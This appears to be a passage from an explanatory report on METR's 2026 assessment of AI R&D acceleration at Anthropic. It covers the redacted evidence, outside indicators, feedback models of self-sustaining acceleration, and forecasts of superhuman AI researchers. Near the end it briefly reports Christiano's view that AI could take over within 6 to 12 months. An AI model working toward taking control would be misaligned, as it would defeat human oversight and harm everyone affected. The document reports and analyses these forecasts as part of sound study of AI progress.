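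The 80 percent refers to the extra speed, not the share of research that AI does. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though some researchers saw "signs of life". For now, the speedup comes mostly from people getting more done with AI's help.

### What readers cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, measurements from intermediate stages of development, forecasts for future models and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this material could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed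 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this finding on trust, although it is one of the most important for predicting a runaway. It also covers only one year, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might not become serious until AI does much more of the research.

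METR had some reason to be tactful, since it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. None of this gives a strong reason to think that METR exaggerated the acceleration. The evidence it could not publish may well be stronger than the benchmark scores, but METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

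### Evidence from outside Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster, run more experiments and give agents harder tasks than before. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results.

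If AI is speeding up research, the effect should eventually show in the number of discoveries. In a note from August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for this effect in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records don't rely on a company's account of itself, but they are slow to show an acceleration in AI research because companies keep their best training methods secret. The solution of a Millennium Prize problem, which Patel cites, came after the note appeared.

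If AI found more mathematical proofs or software flaws, that would show it had become more capable, but most of these discoveries would not help anyone build better AI. Better algorithms might help, but somebody would still have to separate AI's contribution from people's, as METR did in April for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

### From faster progress to self-sustaining acceleration

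Feedback with half the strength needed to sustain itself would eventually double the pace of progress. A doubling could also be an early stage of runaway feedback. The two cases differ in whether the pace keeps rising when outside inputs stop growing. Anthropic is still adding staff and computers, so a doubling there would not yet show which case applies.

Keeping up the faster pace takes more and more AI help, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. If algorithmic efficiency grows in step with research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, it can keep growing at 2.5 times its old rate only if research effort grows about 16-fold a year instead of threefold. AI would have to supply most of the extra effort.

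Cotra estimates how much AI must already be helping. If better algorithms and more computing power for training each contributed half of the old pace, and growth in computing power has not sped up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If this matters as much as their own work, AI must make their work about 4 to 9 times as effective, which is the square of that factor. She raises the estimate to roughly 10 because the easy ideas are now running out faster.

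Cotra's result is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal emoji polls in October, when they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. The agreement is not strong confirmation, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's result depends heavily on the weight given to researchers' work. If that weight is one third, as the work's share of costs suggests, the factor of 2 to 3 has to be cubed, and the range becomes 8 to 27 even before the adjustment for harder ideas.

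Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback into three links and considers what METR's findings say about each:

| Link | Davidson's change of view |
|---|---|
| More capable AI adds research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour adds to total research effort | Stronger, but computing power could still become a bottleneck |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | A little stronger |

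The first change matters for the earlier calibration, in which each point of capability added about 9 percent to research effort, short of the 15 percent threshold. The data used in that calibration predate most of METR's evidence, so the feedback may since have moved closer to the threshold.

For the second link, Davidson argues that the doubling rules out a very strict bottleneck, since progress has sped up even though only labour has grown faster. This depends on METR being right that AI labour caused most of the change. Even if it did, a looser bottleneck could stop the acceleration later. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weights in Whitfill and Wu's formula, with a σ of 0.8, so neither can fully replace the other. With a fixed stock of computers, 10 times as much labour raises research effort 2.7-fold, 100 times as much raises it 5.3-fold, and no amount can raise it more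 than 16-fold. The 10-fold case resembles what Cotra thinks has happened at Anthropic, but the feedback would eventually fade.

Davidson therefore distinguishes two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's work. He thinks the work is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is already better at this research, and improving faster, than he had realised. He thinks it is only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, which he still considers uncertain. Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than people can handle.

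### Extrapolations

Cotra writes that, if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". This assumes that better AI will keep speeding up researchers by more and more, and that the gains will outrun the growing difficulty of the research. The size of that effect makes an enormous difference. The following invented calculation starts from a pace of twice the old rate and shows how long Anthropic would take to make ten years of progress at the old rate, an arbitrary target:

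| What happens to the pace | Pace after six months | Time to make ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the old rate | 1 | 10 years |
| Stays at twice the old rate | 2 | 5 years |
| Doubles every calendar year | 2.8 | 2.2 years |
| Doubles with every two years' worth of progress | 3.1 | 1.4 years |
| Doubles with every year's worth of progress | 6.5 | 0.7 years |

Only the last assumption gives ten years of progress within a year. By the end, AI would be making a year's worth of progress about every four hours, much less time than it takes to train a large model. That is absurdly fast, but even if the pace could never exceed 20 times the old rate, the ten years of progress would still take only about a year. The forecast depends far more on whether the pace keeps doubling in the next few months than on how fast research could eventually go.

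The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published the most prominent forecast based on METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with the overall pace doubling and AI causing 80 percent of that doubling, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. By this estimate, the acceleration is five months ahead of their scenario. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

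Three months earlier, the one of them who expected the fastest progress had put only a 50 percent chance on such a researcher before 2029. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had hardly changed from the previous ones. Their preferred method at that time assumed that AI's benefit to programmers, measured as the speed it adds, doubles at a steady rate. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the benefit is 1, and three doublings would make them three, five and then nine times as fast. They extended this trend until AI could replace human programmers.

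The November update assumes that METR's central figures are about right and that a speed-up of this size is an early part of a longer rise. The first assumption could easily be wrong. If the true acceleration were 1.3, which would not surprise METR, and AI caused 80 percent of it, AI would be multiplying the pace by only about 1.2. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year, so 1.2 would be no reason to change a forecast. The second assumption needs evidence about how each gain contributes to the next, which METR could not publish.

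Others have also shifted to early forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Christiano's forecast and METR's result are both compatible with his old argument for a gradual start.

Forecasts made before METR's assessment gave much later dates. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model that predicted AI would automate 99 percent of AI research in about 2032. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on an April and May survey about when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of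 accurate predictions) said 2047.

The panel had not seen METR's findings, and its question covered many kinds of work besides AI research. If progress accelerates mainly on tasks with checkable answers, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, AI could take over AI research long before it matched professionals in every field. But the disagreement remains, because the AI Futures Project also gives substantial odds to AI beating experts at nearly everything before 2028. The panel's dates make sense only if the feedback stays weak, starts much later or fails to carry over to most other work. The dates only summarise the panel's judgements, so they do not show which of these it had in mind.

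Repeating METR's measurement in mid-2027 could test the most extreme extrapolations, because a pace 6.5 times the old one would be hard to miss. It would be much harder to tell whether the pace had stayed at twice the old one or risen to about three times, since METR's present estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam found that AI handles far shorter tasks inside companies than benchmarks suggest, which is another reason to measure real research. Benchmarks are also becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.
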